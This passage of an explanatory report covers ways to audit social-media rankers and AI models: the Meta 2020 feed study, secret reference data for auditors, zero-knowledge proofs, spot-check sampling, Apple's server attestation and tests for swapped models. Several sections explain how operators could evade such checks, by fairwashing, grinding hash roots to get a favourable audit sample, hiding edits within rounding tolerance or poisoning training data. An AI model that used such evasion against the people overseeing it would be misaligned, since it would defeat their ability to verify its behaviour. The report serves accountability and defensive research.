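Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their results and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. In the same report, an editor at *Science* said that no correction was warranted. *Reply to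 González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures. These statements could all be true, because Meta may have told the researchers about measures that the publications did not explicitly mention.

The comparison between the two feeds as they ran that autumn is still valid, because the study assigned users to feeds at random and both groups lived through the same election. But the results no longer support conclusions about Facebook's usual algorithm. The same caution applies to the project's tests of feeds without reshared posts and feeds with fewer posts from like-minded sources, which used the same changing baseline.

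The consequence for the polarization finding is less clear. If the measures made the algorithmic feed calmer than usual, any harm from the usual ranking would have been harder to detect. But Bagchi and colleagues didn't measure attitudes, so their letter isn't evidence that the usual ranking polarizes people.

The experiment would also have been limited with a stable algorithm, because participants with a chronological feed still read posts by friends whose feeds the algorithm had arranged. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials rest on assumptions that can easily fail on social media, especially when the question concerns society as a whole. If an algorithm rewards angry posts and politicians respond by writing more of them, everyone reads those posts, including people in the chronological group.

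Bagchi and colleagues note that the academics had to register their plans before the experiment, while platforms don't register even major changes to their algorithms. If Meta had published a dated list of changes, the academics could have compared the feeds separately before and after each one. A company that knows researchers are studying it could also change its algorithm to improve its image. There is no evidence that Meta did so in 2020, when acting against false claims of fraud was an obvious reason to change the algorithm.

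The results have also become dated. Facebook has since made many changes that reduce the visibility of news and posts about political and social issues, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). Meta did not repeat the study for the 2024 election, a decision that US senator Edward Markey called disappointing in a letter to the company.

### Reference data that the operator hasn't seen

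An operator might also deliberately give an auditor different answers from the ones its users get. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines what an auditor with black-box access can do about this. The auditor sends the platform a set of cases, such as posts by two groups of users, and checks whether the answers treat the groups equally. It also checks whether the answers are believable by comparing them with what it already knows about the task, for example from a public collection of posts that experts have labelled.

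The paper proves that if the platform knows everything the auditor will compare its answers with, it can always appear both fair and honest. The auditor must accept at least one set of fair answers as believable, because otherwise it could condemn the platform without an audit. A platform that knows the auditor's standard also knows which answers would meet it, so a good result is little evidence that the platform is fair or honest.

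The auditor can solve this by collecting and labelling its own cases and keeping them secret. Suppose it has labelled 200 posts and expects an honest system to disagree with its labels on at most 30. If the platform's answers look perfectly even-handed but disagree on 45, they probably don't come from the system that users face. The choice of limit matters because a lower one would lead the auditor to accuse honest platforms, and a higher one would lead it to miss dishonest ones.

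Secrecy doesn't guarantee that an auditor will catch a dishonest platform. In the paper's model, the chance of doing so depends on how far the auditor's own labels are from equal treatment, relative to the tolerance. If the labels come out equal for both groups, the chance is zero, because answers that look fair will also look accurate. The model is also deliberately pessimistic in assuming that the platform receives all the questions at once and can recognise them as an audit. The paper's experiments used standard tables and image collections, not a live feed.

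The public also can't check the auditor if the data is private. A cryptographic commitment to the cases would help, as it would with test questions for chatbots, but the auditor would need new cases after revealing the old ones. Alternatively, the operator could commit to one model in advance.

### A ceiling on harmful recommendations

Regulators increasingly treat a single number, such as the average harm score a classifier gives to posts recommended to children, as evidence that a platform is safe. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) asked when such a number still limits real harm if the platform works to improve the number rather than the feed.

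The weakness is that a classifier may score two versions of the same message differently. HateCheck, a public test set for hate-speech detectors, includes "I hate women" and "I detest women". If a classifier gave one sentence 0.90 and the other 0.10, the average for the feed would depend on which version people saw, although the harm is the same. Burnat and Davidson propose the following repair:

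1. Before the audit, the auditor publishes groups of versions that have the same meaning, after people have checked them.
2. Every version receives the highest score that any version in its group gets.
3. The auditor finds the lowest of these scores among the harmful groups.
4. Dividing the feed's average score by that number gives a ceiling on the share of recommendations that are harmful.

In their example, every harmful group scores at least 0.85, and a platform passes if its average score is no higher than 0.20. Each harmful recommendation adds at least 0.85 to the total, so a passing platform's harmful share can't exceed 0.20 / 0.85 = 0.235, whichever versions it shows. If the auditor had scored each version separately, a harmful one could have scored as low as 0.10. The ceiling would then be 0.20 / 0.10 = 2, or 200% of recommendations, which is too high to rule out any harmful share.

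The true share could be far below the 23.5% ceiling. The ceiling also has to rise to allow for mislabelled posts, and would be 26.5% if the worst-case allowance were 0.03. Deciding which versions mean the same thing takes judgement, and a chain of small differences can connect two posts that mean different things. The guarantee doesn't cover new versions outside the published list, sampling error, or a platform that bargains with the regulator over the rules. Burnat and Davidson tested the method on synthetic data and don't claim that it is ready for audits under British or EU law.

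Burnat and Davidson publish the auditor's standard, whereas Garcia Bourrée and colleagues want it kept secret. The two proposals are compatible because they address different kinds of dishonesty. Burnat and Davidson's ceiling holds for any choice of versions the platform makes, so the platform gains nothing by knowing the groups. But the ceiling is worthless if the platform supplies a false record of what it recommended, because the calculation depends on that record.

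### Measuring from the user's side

In many industries, academics can produce their own data if a company refuses to share. But *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* points out that social media companies hold their data exclusively. Researchers can partly get around this by collecting what appears on users' screens.

One way to study a ranking system is to create test accounts, let software operate them and record their feeds. If groups of accounts differ in only one habit, as in the diet-video test suggested for TikTok, differences between their feeds show how the ranking reacts to that habit. The method exposes no real person's data, but scripted accounts lack friends and years of history, and they can't show whether a feed changes anyone's mind. The platform may also ban the accounts, as TikTok did during the audit that failed in Italy.

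Data donation uses real people's feeds. Volunteers give researchers a copy of their data, which EU law entitles them to request from the platform, or install a browser extension that records what they see. A French institute used a sample of what users had seen to discover that X's advertising archive was incomplete. But volunteers aren't typical users, their feeds contain other people's posts, and the platform decides what goes into the copy it provides. If a large panel had recorded its Facebook feeds throughout the autumn of 2020, it could have revealed the fall in untrustworthy news soon after it began, but researchers would still have needed Meta's records to find the cause.

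To learn how a ranking affects people, researchers have to change it. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did this on X without the company's help, in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed after X delivered it. A large language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others, while control groups kept X's order.

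The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer, and those who saw more became colder by about the same amount. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

The extension worked in a web browser but not in X's phone app, and ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts. It could only rearrange posts that X had already selected, so the researchers couldn't see what X had left out or why. The experiment compared X's order with the researchers' alternatives, so it doesn't establish how much hostility X's own ranking adds. But the researchers didn't need X's collaboration, controlled the change themselves, and could record what each participant received. Tucker, who had co-led the Meta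 project, discussed the method in *Science* with his colleague Jenny Allen. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that real-world experiments on the effects of a platform's features generally require the platform's collaboration, which is rare.

Browser experiments can also run for longer. One showed 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X either their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 election. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

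Another team needed no extension, because X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Its experiment found that X's algorithm shifted users' political opinions to the right, according to PsyPost. The researchers suspected that turning an algorithm off had little effect in earlier studies because first exposure to it has a lasting effect on users' behaviour, such as which accounts they follow. The Meta experiment couldn't have detected this effect, since everyone in it had already been using the algorithmic feed.

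## ZkAudit: proving what a secret model did

A commitment fixes the model that an operator has promised to use, but doesn't show that the operator used it. Twitter released its ranking code without the model's weights. Soon afterwards, *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*, by Daniel Kang and three colleagues (2023), proposed a way for the company to prove that the weights had produced a given ranking without revealing them. Kang thought the company had good reasons for secrecy. He told Weiss (2023), in *These researchers are terrified of A.I*, that the weights are a trade secret and contain a lot of private data.

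Under the proposal, Twitter would publish a commitment to its ranking model. A user who suspected the company of suppressing a post would ask for the scores of that post and the posts in her timeline. Twitter would send the scores, each with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model had computed it from the stated inputs. If the missing post scored higher than the posts she saw, something other than the model had kept it out of her timeline.

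Kang's team released the software, zkml, with three sample proofs for a stand-in model. Checking a proof took 8.4 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop, but making one took far longer. Kang put it at six hours in September 2023, according to a third-party copy of his posts on X.

### How a proof can hide its evidence

In explaining zero-knowledge proofs, Kang mentions someone who proves she has solved a sudoku without showing the solution. A well-known procedure for this needs only paper and envelopes. Suppose Ann has solved the puzzle and Ben doubts it.

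1. Ann replaces the digits using a secret random code, so that every 1 becomes a 7, for example, and every 2 becomes a 4.
2. She puts the 81 coded digits into sealed envelopes and lays them out as a grid.
3. Ben picks one row, one column, one 3×3 box, or the squares that the puzzle's author filled in. That gives him 28 choices.
4. Ann opens only those envelopes. In a row, column or box, Ben checks that all nine digits differ. In the filled-in squares, he checks that a single code turns the printed digits into Ann's.
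5. They start again with a new code and new envelopes.

If Ann has no solution, at least one of the 28 checks must fail, so she passes a round at most 27 times in 28. Her chance of passing 500 rounds is at most (27/28)<sup>500</sup>, or about 1 in 79 million. Ben learns nothing about the solution, because an opened row shows him nine different digits in a random order, and the new code stops him from combining rounds. Ann must seal the envelopes before Ben chooses, because if she knew his choice, she could fill in that row correctly and put nonsense everywhere else.

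A proof about a model follows the same order. The grid now holds the model's weights and every intermediate number in the calculation, and commitments replace the envelopes. The rules are arithmetic, such as requiring three numbers in a row to satisfy a × b = c, or a pair of numbers to appear in a published table.

Opening parts of this grid would reveal the weights, so the software turns the grid into curves and tests them at a random point. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different curves of degree one million meet at most a million times. If the software picks the point from more than 10^70 numbers, a false grid has almost no chance of passing. The software also mixes in random numbers so the value at that point reveals nothing about the weights.

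Ben doesn't have to be present either. The software computes his choice by hashing the commitments, so Ann can't know it before she has sealed everything. The result is a short file that anyone can check.

### Commit, train, answer

Kang and four colleagues later extended the idea from single scores to the way a model was trained. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, call their protocol ZkAudit. It works like this:

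1. The operator hashes every training example and publishes the hashes.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training will use the examples. If the operator chose the order, it could use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model.
3. The operator trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and the software proves that each step followed correctly from the committed examples.
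4. The operator publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An outsider sends a question in the form of a program that takes the data and the weights as its inputs.
6. The operator runs the program and publishes the answer, with a proof that the program ran on the committed data and weights.

The outsider learns only the answer and the model's architecture. The operator can refuse questions, and would have to refuse some, because a valid question could be a program that prints out the training data.

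The proofs of training protect against an employee who later edits the weights, for example to demote posts about the dam, because the edited weights would no longer match those at the end of the chain of proofs. But the same employee could add ten thousand false examples to the data before the operator hashed it. ZkAudit does not protect against such poisoning, as its designers acknowledge.

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, whereas models use decimals, so the operator has to convert the model. Careless rounding during this conversion can make it much less accurate. In one of the paper's examples, two probabilities that should be 1/3 and 2/3 come out as 1/4 and 1/2. With better rounding, the team's image classifiers lost 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. When the team rounded every division down, accuracy on another image test fell by as much as 11.3 points.

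### The censorship audit

One of the audits that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried checks whether a recommender system is censoring an item. Their program calculates the item's quantile, the share of other items that the model scores lower for the same user. If the model scores the dam photo above 570 of 600 randomly chosen posts, the photo is at about the 95th percentile for that neighbour. If she scrolls past hundreds of lower-scoring posts and never sees it, the model's score isn't the reason.

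The test used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The training set had 900,188 ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. The recommender was a small version of a design from Facebook. It represented each user and each film by 100 numbers and fed them through two layers to predict a rating. It had about a million parameters.

The number of items to sample depends on the precision the auditor wants:

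n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε<sup>2</sup>)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the risk of exceeding it. The sample sizes in the paper correspond to a risk of 10%.

| | Error of at most 5 points | Error of at most 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Items scored | 600 | 14,979 |
| Actual error | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Cost | $0.42 | $10.59 |
| Computing time implied by the cost | 20 minutes | 8.2 hours |

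The paper gives no proving time for this audit, so the times in the table are calculated from the $1.286 an hour that the team paid for a cloud computer. They come to about two seconds per item. The recommender's prediction error matched that of the ordinary version.

These low prices exclude the proof of training. An audit that required two trainings cost $8,456, so one training accounts for roughly $4,200. These figures are estimates, because the team ran the training in full but only estimated what all its proofs would cost. The larger sample is also four times the number of films in the collection. Scoring every film once would have been cheaper and exact, so sampling on this scale makes sense only for a platform with far more items. Nobody had censored a film in MovieLens, so the experiment measured the audit's price and precision but did not test whether it would detect censorship.

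### From films to language models

X's current ranker is a transformer, so language models are a better guide than the film recommender to how much computation it would take to prove a modern feed. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) speeds up proving by splitting a proof into parts that a computer can produce in parallel. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) times an earlier system, zkLLM, to compare it with a new method that needs less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) concerns proofs of training and reports how long it takes to prove the parts of a model's calculation that it covers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) converts DeepSeek-V3, a much larger Chinese model, into a provable form called ZK-DeepSeek.

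| Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to make it | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | A run on 64 tokens (words or parts of words) | 30.6 seconds | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One run, using zkLLM | 388.3 seconds | Anchuri and colleagues |
| Largest model tested | 13 billion | Parts of a run on 512 tokens | 130.6 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
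| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | One matrix multiplication for 24 tokens | 57 hours | Wang |

The machines and the coverage differ between rows, so the rows don't form a trend. The last row covers one multiplication, which uses 3.7 million of the model's 671 billion weights. By Wang's figures, about 54 of the 57 hours went on proofs about the weights, and the operator can reuse those proofs for later questions. Proving another component, softmax, took 11 hours. Wang gives no time for a complete run, and expects a version for graphics processors to be several orders of magnitude faster. Checking any of these component proofs took about a third of a second.

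Older estimates of proving times for chatbots were even longer. *DiFR* (2025) cites an extrapolation that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments. This is probably too high, because it assumes a separate proof for every token. A single proof can cover many tokens once the answer is finished, as the 512-token result in *zkLLMPoT* suggests.

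A feed has to appear in about a second. Running GPT-2 on 64 tokens took Sanjaya and colleagues' server 0.095 seconds, and even their faster proof took over 320 times as long. An operator could deliver proofs later, but it would need hundreds of times the computing power it uses for ranking to prove everything. For the film recommender, which has only a million parameters, a proof takes two seconds and costs 0.07 cents per item. At that rate, proving the scores of the 1,700 or so candidate posts behind a single X feed would take one machine 56 minutes and cost $1.20. A platform that served a million feeds a day would pay $1.2 million a day.

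Smaller publishers face an easier task. Giza, which sells this technology, claims to attach proofs to the recommendations on the news site Rekt News.

Coarser rounding won't close the gap. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) tested nine language models at different levels of precision. Proofs could take over 1,200 times as long if the model's numbers weren't first converted to suitable whole numbers. But using fewer digits after that did not reduce the time proportionally, and the models' answers suffered most when the intermediate values, rather than the weights, lost precision. An operator also has to serve users the rounded version of its model. If it served the original and proved the rounded one, small differences in the scores would be normal, and a small manipulation could go unnoticed.

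### Proofs that accept a small chance of error

Anchuri and colleagues give up certainty for speed. In their method, the server runs the model, records the value of every artificial neuron and commits to the whole record in a hash tree. The checker then picks a random neuron in the last layer. She asks for its value and the values that feed into it, and uses the committed weights to recalculate the neuron's value from those inputs. She then picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check, continuing back through the model until she reaches the user's question.

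The team first considered checking isolated neurons anywhere in the network. That failed because two models may calculate nearly the same values in their early layers and differ only towards the end, so most checks would have passed.

For Llama-2-7B, the server needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to its record, compared with 388.3 seconds for the full proof. The checker receives a larger file, 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. The file also contains some of the model's weights and internal values, so the method is not zero-knowledge. An operator might accept disclosing these to an auditor bound by confidentiality, but hardly to the public.

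The guarantee is also weaker. It covers only an operator that secretly uses a model whose answers differ substantially from the promised model's. When the team tried to forge records for Llama-2, none of 3.5 million path checks came close to passing, but someone may find a better attack. A model retrained only to play down the dam might differ too little on other questions for the guarantee to apply. Hardware attestation also requires less computation, but it requires trusting the chip's maker.

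### Checking a sample of decisions

An operator doesn't have to prove every decision if outsiders can check a random sample. Suppose a platform records a million ranking decisions a day, each with the post, the inputs, the score and the model version. Someone has altered 1,000 of the recorded scores, so the committed model would not have produced them. An auditor picks 3,000 entries at random and demands a proof for each.

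A single check misses the alterations with probability 1 − p, where p is the altered share. All n checks miss them with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. So the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.95

| Share of entries altered | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of decisions that were altered and hardly at all on the size of the record, so 3,000 checks would also be enough for a billion decisions. At the speed Sanjaya and colleagues reached with GPT-2, one server could produce 3,000 proofs in about 26 hours. Sampling therefore makes proofs practical long before it is possible to attach one to every feed.

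Random checks are unlikely to catch a change to a single post. If the dam photo were the only altered entry among a million, 3,000 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. The woman would have to ask for the proof of her own entry, as Kang proposed.

The platform must commit to its record before anyone draws the sample. It could publish the root of a hash tree over the day's decisions at midnight, and the auditor could draw the 3,000 entry numbers the next morning. If the platform knew the numbers before it published the root, it could correct those 3,000 entries and leave the other alterations in place, and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

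Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest that an operator without a public source of random numbers could derive them from the root itself. For spot checks, this would be dangerous because the platform could change a meaningless character in the record to get a new root and therefore a new sample. Each sample has a 5% chance of missing every altered entry, so the platform would need only about 20 attempts to find one that did. The auditor should instead use a draw that nobody controls, such as a public lottery held after midnight. She should also count every missing proof as a failure, or the platform could blame a technical fault whenever the sample included an altered entry.

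### What a proof leaves open

A proof doesn't show that the model's inputs are true. If a thousand fake accounts report the dam photo as abuse, or the platform invents the reports, a model that counts reports will give the photo a low score, and the proof of that score will be valid. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues write that an auditor of Twitter would also need assurance that the input data was valid and that the software had prepared it correctly. They suggest adding proofs for database queries. Such a proof can show that a number came from the platform's database, but not that the number was true when someone entered it.

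Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has recommended that X record all posts, likes and reposts on a blockchain, according to ForkLog. That would make it hard to backdate or delete entries, though fake accounts could still like posts.

Posts can also disappear before ranking. Kang's proposal covers only the ranking model and leaves the other steps to other tools. If a blocklist stops the dam photo, or the software never retrieves it as a candidate, there is no score to prove. Random checks don't help, because auditors can only sample entries that exist. The platform could instead give every author a signed receipt at upload and log the outcome of every later step. If the log had no entry for her photo, the woman could use the receipt to prove that one was missing.

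A proof also does not establish what appeared on anyone's screen. A platform could produce proofs only for auditors and use a biased model for everyone else, which Anchuri and colleagues call "fairwashing". Kang's proposal offers some protection, because the user compares the proven scores with her own timeline.

A rule can be unfair even when its inputs are true and every step is proved, as Kim argued in reply to Kroll and colleagues. ZkAudit can measure how a model or its data treats different groups, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of such an audit at $108 for about a thousand images. But people have to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable.

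## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: proving which software a server runs

Attestation is a statement, signed by a computer's hardware, of what software the computer is running. Unlike zero-knowledge proofs, it is fast enough for a live service. Apple has relied on it since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run AI models too large for an iPhone. The system is a large working example of a service whose servers must prove what they are running before anyone sends them data. Apple built it to protect privacy, not to make its answers accountable, but a feed or chatbot could use the same method.

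A model has to read a request to answer it, so encryption can't hide the request from the server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that researchers generally can't verify a cloud service's promise not to log certain data, and that a later version of the service might start logging it without their noticing. Users have the same problem with a platform that promises not to demote posts about the dam.

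### From the published software to the phone

Apple's solution links the software that researchers can read to the server that receives the request:

1. Apple enters the measurements of each software version, which are hashes of its code, in a transparency log. Nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.
2. Apple publishes the software, so that researchers can hash it themselves and compare the result with the log.
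3. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software. It runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can add code while the server is running.
4. The server sends the phone a signed attestation with its measurements and a public key. The matching private key stays in a protected part of the chip, the Secure Enclave, and can't be copied out.
5. The phone checks that Apple has certified the server's hardware and that the measurements match a version in the log. If either check fails, it sends nothing. Otherwise it encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.

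Suppose an engineer adds a line of code that saves a copy of every request. The altered software has a different hash, so phones will not send requests to servers running it unless Apple adds the new version to the log. If Apple does, researchers can find the line when they get the software.

Researchers may have to wait to inspect a new version, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days between logging a version and publishing it. A platform that copied this rule could log a ranking change on 10 August and not publish the software until 8 November, after an early-November election.

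A measurement would be of little use if staff could log in afterwards and change the running server. Apple therefore left out remote shells, which administrators normally use to type commands on a distant machine.

Apple also makes it hard for someone who has corrupted one server to steer a chosen user's requests to it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the request carries nothing that identifies the user to the software that assigns servers.

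### What researchers can inspect

Researchers can study the system on their own Macs with the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. They can list the releases, check that the log is consistent, start a release in a simulated server, modify the software, and run demonstration models on it. These experiments show how the software handles a request, but not how Apple's production models would answer it.

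Apple has released source code for only some components, including those that handle attestation and enforce the log, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*. For the rest, researchers must work from machine code, which is much harder to read. Apple pays between $50,000 and $1 million for serious flaws. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that outside auditors and some researchers had access before the public release in October 2024.

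It is harder to say what researchers have found. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, its 2026 announcement of an extension to Google's data centres, Apple promised them access to live servers but didn't mention any results of their work so far.

Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over provisioning, the process by which it checks and certifies new servers. This can give some assurance that the certified machines are genuine, but users can't learn from it whether the models on those machines give honest answers.

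### The same chain for a feed

Suppose the platform that demoted the dam photo adopted Apple's method. Measuring the code would not be enough, since the ranking also depends on the model, the settings and the lists that the code loads. Apple protects its model files in the same way as its code. A platform could extend this to everything that affects the ranking:

| Part of the system | What the platform would log | What outsiders could establish | What they still couldn't tell |
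|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking code | A hash, with the software published | Which rules the servers apply | Whether the rules are fair |
| Model weights | A hash | When the model changed | What the model has learned |
| Thresholds and ranking weights | The values, or a commitment to them | When anyone changed them | The effect of values that remain secret |
| Chatbot's system prompt | The text, or a commitment to it | When anyone changed it | How the model will interpret it |
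| Photo blocklist | A commitment | That everyone faces the same list | What the entries depict |

Settings are the easiest part to overlook. Even Apple's servers accept some settings while running, according to a copy of the contents page of Apple's security guide on ConductAtlas. X's code also lets the company override the two 0.75 discounts while it is running. If the measurements covered only the code, someone could change a discount to 0.5 and the attestation would remain valid.

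To prevent this, the measured software would have to reject any setting or prompt whose hash was not in the log. Nobody could then have loaded Grok's "white genocide" instruction in May 2025 without first logging its hash.

Platforms routinely try different settings on different groups of users, and these experiments create another loophole. A platform could log a harsh setting as a test and then assign the woman with the photo to it. To prevent this, the log would have to list every variant, and the measured code would have to assign users by a fixed rule.

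The hash of the weights would also be less informative if the platform retrained its model every day. Outsiders would see the hash change each time but couldn't tell a routine update from one that trained the model to bury posts about the dam.

Some of Apple's design doesn't carry over to a social network. An iPhone can withhold a request from a server it doesn't trust, but a social network already has its users' posts and reading history. The ranking server would instead have to sign each feed with a key that only the measured software could use. The app, or preferably a browser extension that the platform didn't write, would then reject any feed without a valid signature. A social network also couldn't hide the user's identity from the server as Apple does, because the server has to match a personal feed to a person.

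Like a zero-knowledge proof, the ranker's attestation would not reveal false inputs or posts dropped before ranking. Each server in the information pipeline would need its own attestation to cover the earlier steps.

### Testing for a swapped model

Without attestation, a customer who pays for one model may get a cheaper one, and a chatbot's operator could switch to a model that answers political questions differently. Researchers have tried to detect such swaps from the outputs alone.

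*Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether an image generator is the model it is claimed to be. The test relies on differences in where models draw the line between one concept and another. The researchers blended the internal codes for a corgi and a bagel in varying proportions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 could produce either image when the blend was between 35% and 65% bagel, while for Dreamlike Photoreal the range was 60% to 75%.

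The owner of the genuine model searches for a prompt close to one of its boundaries, so that its pictures vary between two subjects while other models keep drawing the same one. A customer then sends the prompt to the suspect service ten times and calculates

consistency = |2r − 1|

where r is the share of pictures that depart from the original subject. If five of the ten depart from it, the score is 0. If all or none do, it is 1. The service passes if its score is no higher than the one the owner measured on the genuine model.

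Across five open models, the test was right 96% of the time on average, compared with 60% for an earlier method. It was right 80% of the time for Stable Diffusion 2.1, because one of the four other models also passed. These percentages are rough because they come from only five models.

The test works best for an owner who suspects a reseller. When the owner is the suspect, as X would be if people thought it had swapped its own ranker, customers can't rely on the owner to prepare the prompt. A dishonest service could also recognise the prompt by the odd string the search adds to the end, and send that prompt to the genuine model.

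Sending more queries doesn't solve this. Suppose the service can't recognise the test but uses the wrong model for a random 5% of requests. There is still about a 60% chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) that all ten test requests go to the genuine model. If the service uses the wrong model only for questions about the dam, a test about corgis will never reach that model. A small edit to the genuine model might not move the tested boundary. Statistical tests can therefore expose a crude swap, but passing one doesn't establish which model answers other users' requests.

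### Checking a closed model block by block

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a stronger check that uses protected hardware while keeping the model secret. But large models don't fit into an ordinary processor's protected memory, which was at most 16 gigabytes on the team's machine. Protected hardware is also slow. Training a fairly small image model entirely inside it took 31 times as long.

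Their system, AFTUNE, runs the model on normal graphics processors and uses the protected hardware only for checks afterwards:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the original model before it agrees to work for a customer.
2. The model consists of layers, which AFTUNE groups into blocks. While the model runs, the provider saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer their hashes.
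3. The customer later picks some blocks at random.
4. A protected processor at the provider's site loads each chosen block, checks the saved data against the hashes, and repeats the calculation. The customer learns only whether the results agree.

Each block's output is the next block's input, so a provider that falsifies one block has to falsify others or leave a mismatch. The customer can check both fine-tuning, in which the provider trains an existing model further on the customer's data, and the model's later answers.

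| | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for fine-tuning | 11–28% | 18–36% |
| Extra time for an answer | 7–15% | 4–14% |
| Data saved per answer | 0.9–3.2 MB | 0.8–3.8 MB |
| Time to check an answer | 17.5–27 seconds | 6.3–12.5 seconds |

The extra time is modest, but fine-tuning on 2,048 examples produced between 131 and 304 gigabytes of records.

The checks catch cheating more reliably when the provider alters more of the work. If it skips half the training steps, a customer who checks 5% of the blocks has a 99.3% chance of noticing. If it changes 10% of the model's parameters at a single step, even a customer who checks half the blocks has only a 50% to 75% chance of noticing.

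A lasting edit is easier to catch. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, or eight blocks of four. Suppose an employee has altered one block to make the model play down the dam. An auditor who checks one random block in one answer has a one-in-eight chance of finding the edit. Checking one random block in each of 20 answers raises the chance to 1 − (7/8)<sup>20</sup>, or 93%.

Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so the check has to tolerate small disagreements. An attacker could hide a change within that tolerance. Jin and colleagues found this was possible when the model ran in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and they recommend using at least 32 bits. Their experiments used bfloat16 by default, so the extra time per answer may differ at the precision they recommend.

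AFTUNE assumes that the customer supplies the training data and can hash it independently. A platform trains its feed ranker on its own records, so someone else would have to vouch for those records.

### Who controls the chip

All these methods require trust in whoever makes and certifies the hardware. Before Apple's system launched, the security firm Trail of Bits warned in *PCC* (2024) that attestation would give users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple certified an ordinary computer as a genuine server, that computer could falsely report that it was running any version in the log, and a phone couldn't detect this.

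Apple tries to make this difficult. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the machine, and an outside observer monitors the checks that precede certification. Even a false server would receive only a small share of requests and couldn't choose which users they came from.

The extension to Google's data centres uses processors from Intel, graphics chips from NVIDIA and a security chip from Google. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest vendor shouldn't be able to forge it. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the hardware. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview in the summer of 2026.

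However, Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved. The other vendors can help establish what a server is running, but they have no say in which software Apple approves. A server could therefore truthfully attest that it was running a model trained to call the dam safe.

Researchers have published physical attacks on protected hardware, which are a particular concern when the suspected manipulator owns the building that houses the servers.

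Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed how ready such methods are for use by regulators. The paper rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in service, based mainly on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered in May 2026. It also rates each one against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles, such as user or operator. Four of the twenty could help to establish where an answer came from:

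| Method | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the server | 2–3 years away | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | 5–10 years away | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 5–10 years away | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Logs of retrieved sources | In use | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The signed feed described above would need something like the per-answer certificate. Retrieval logs are already in commercial use, but no one could tell from the logs alone whether the provider had altered them.

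Ansari attributes the delay in attestation to companies' product decisions rather than missing technology. Apple's system supports that view, though Apple wasn't among the companies assessed. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater independently assessed seven of the twenty methods, agreed on five and was more cautious about the other two.

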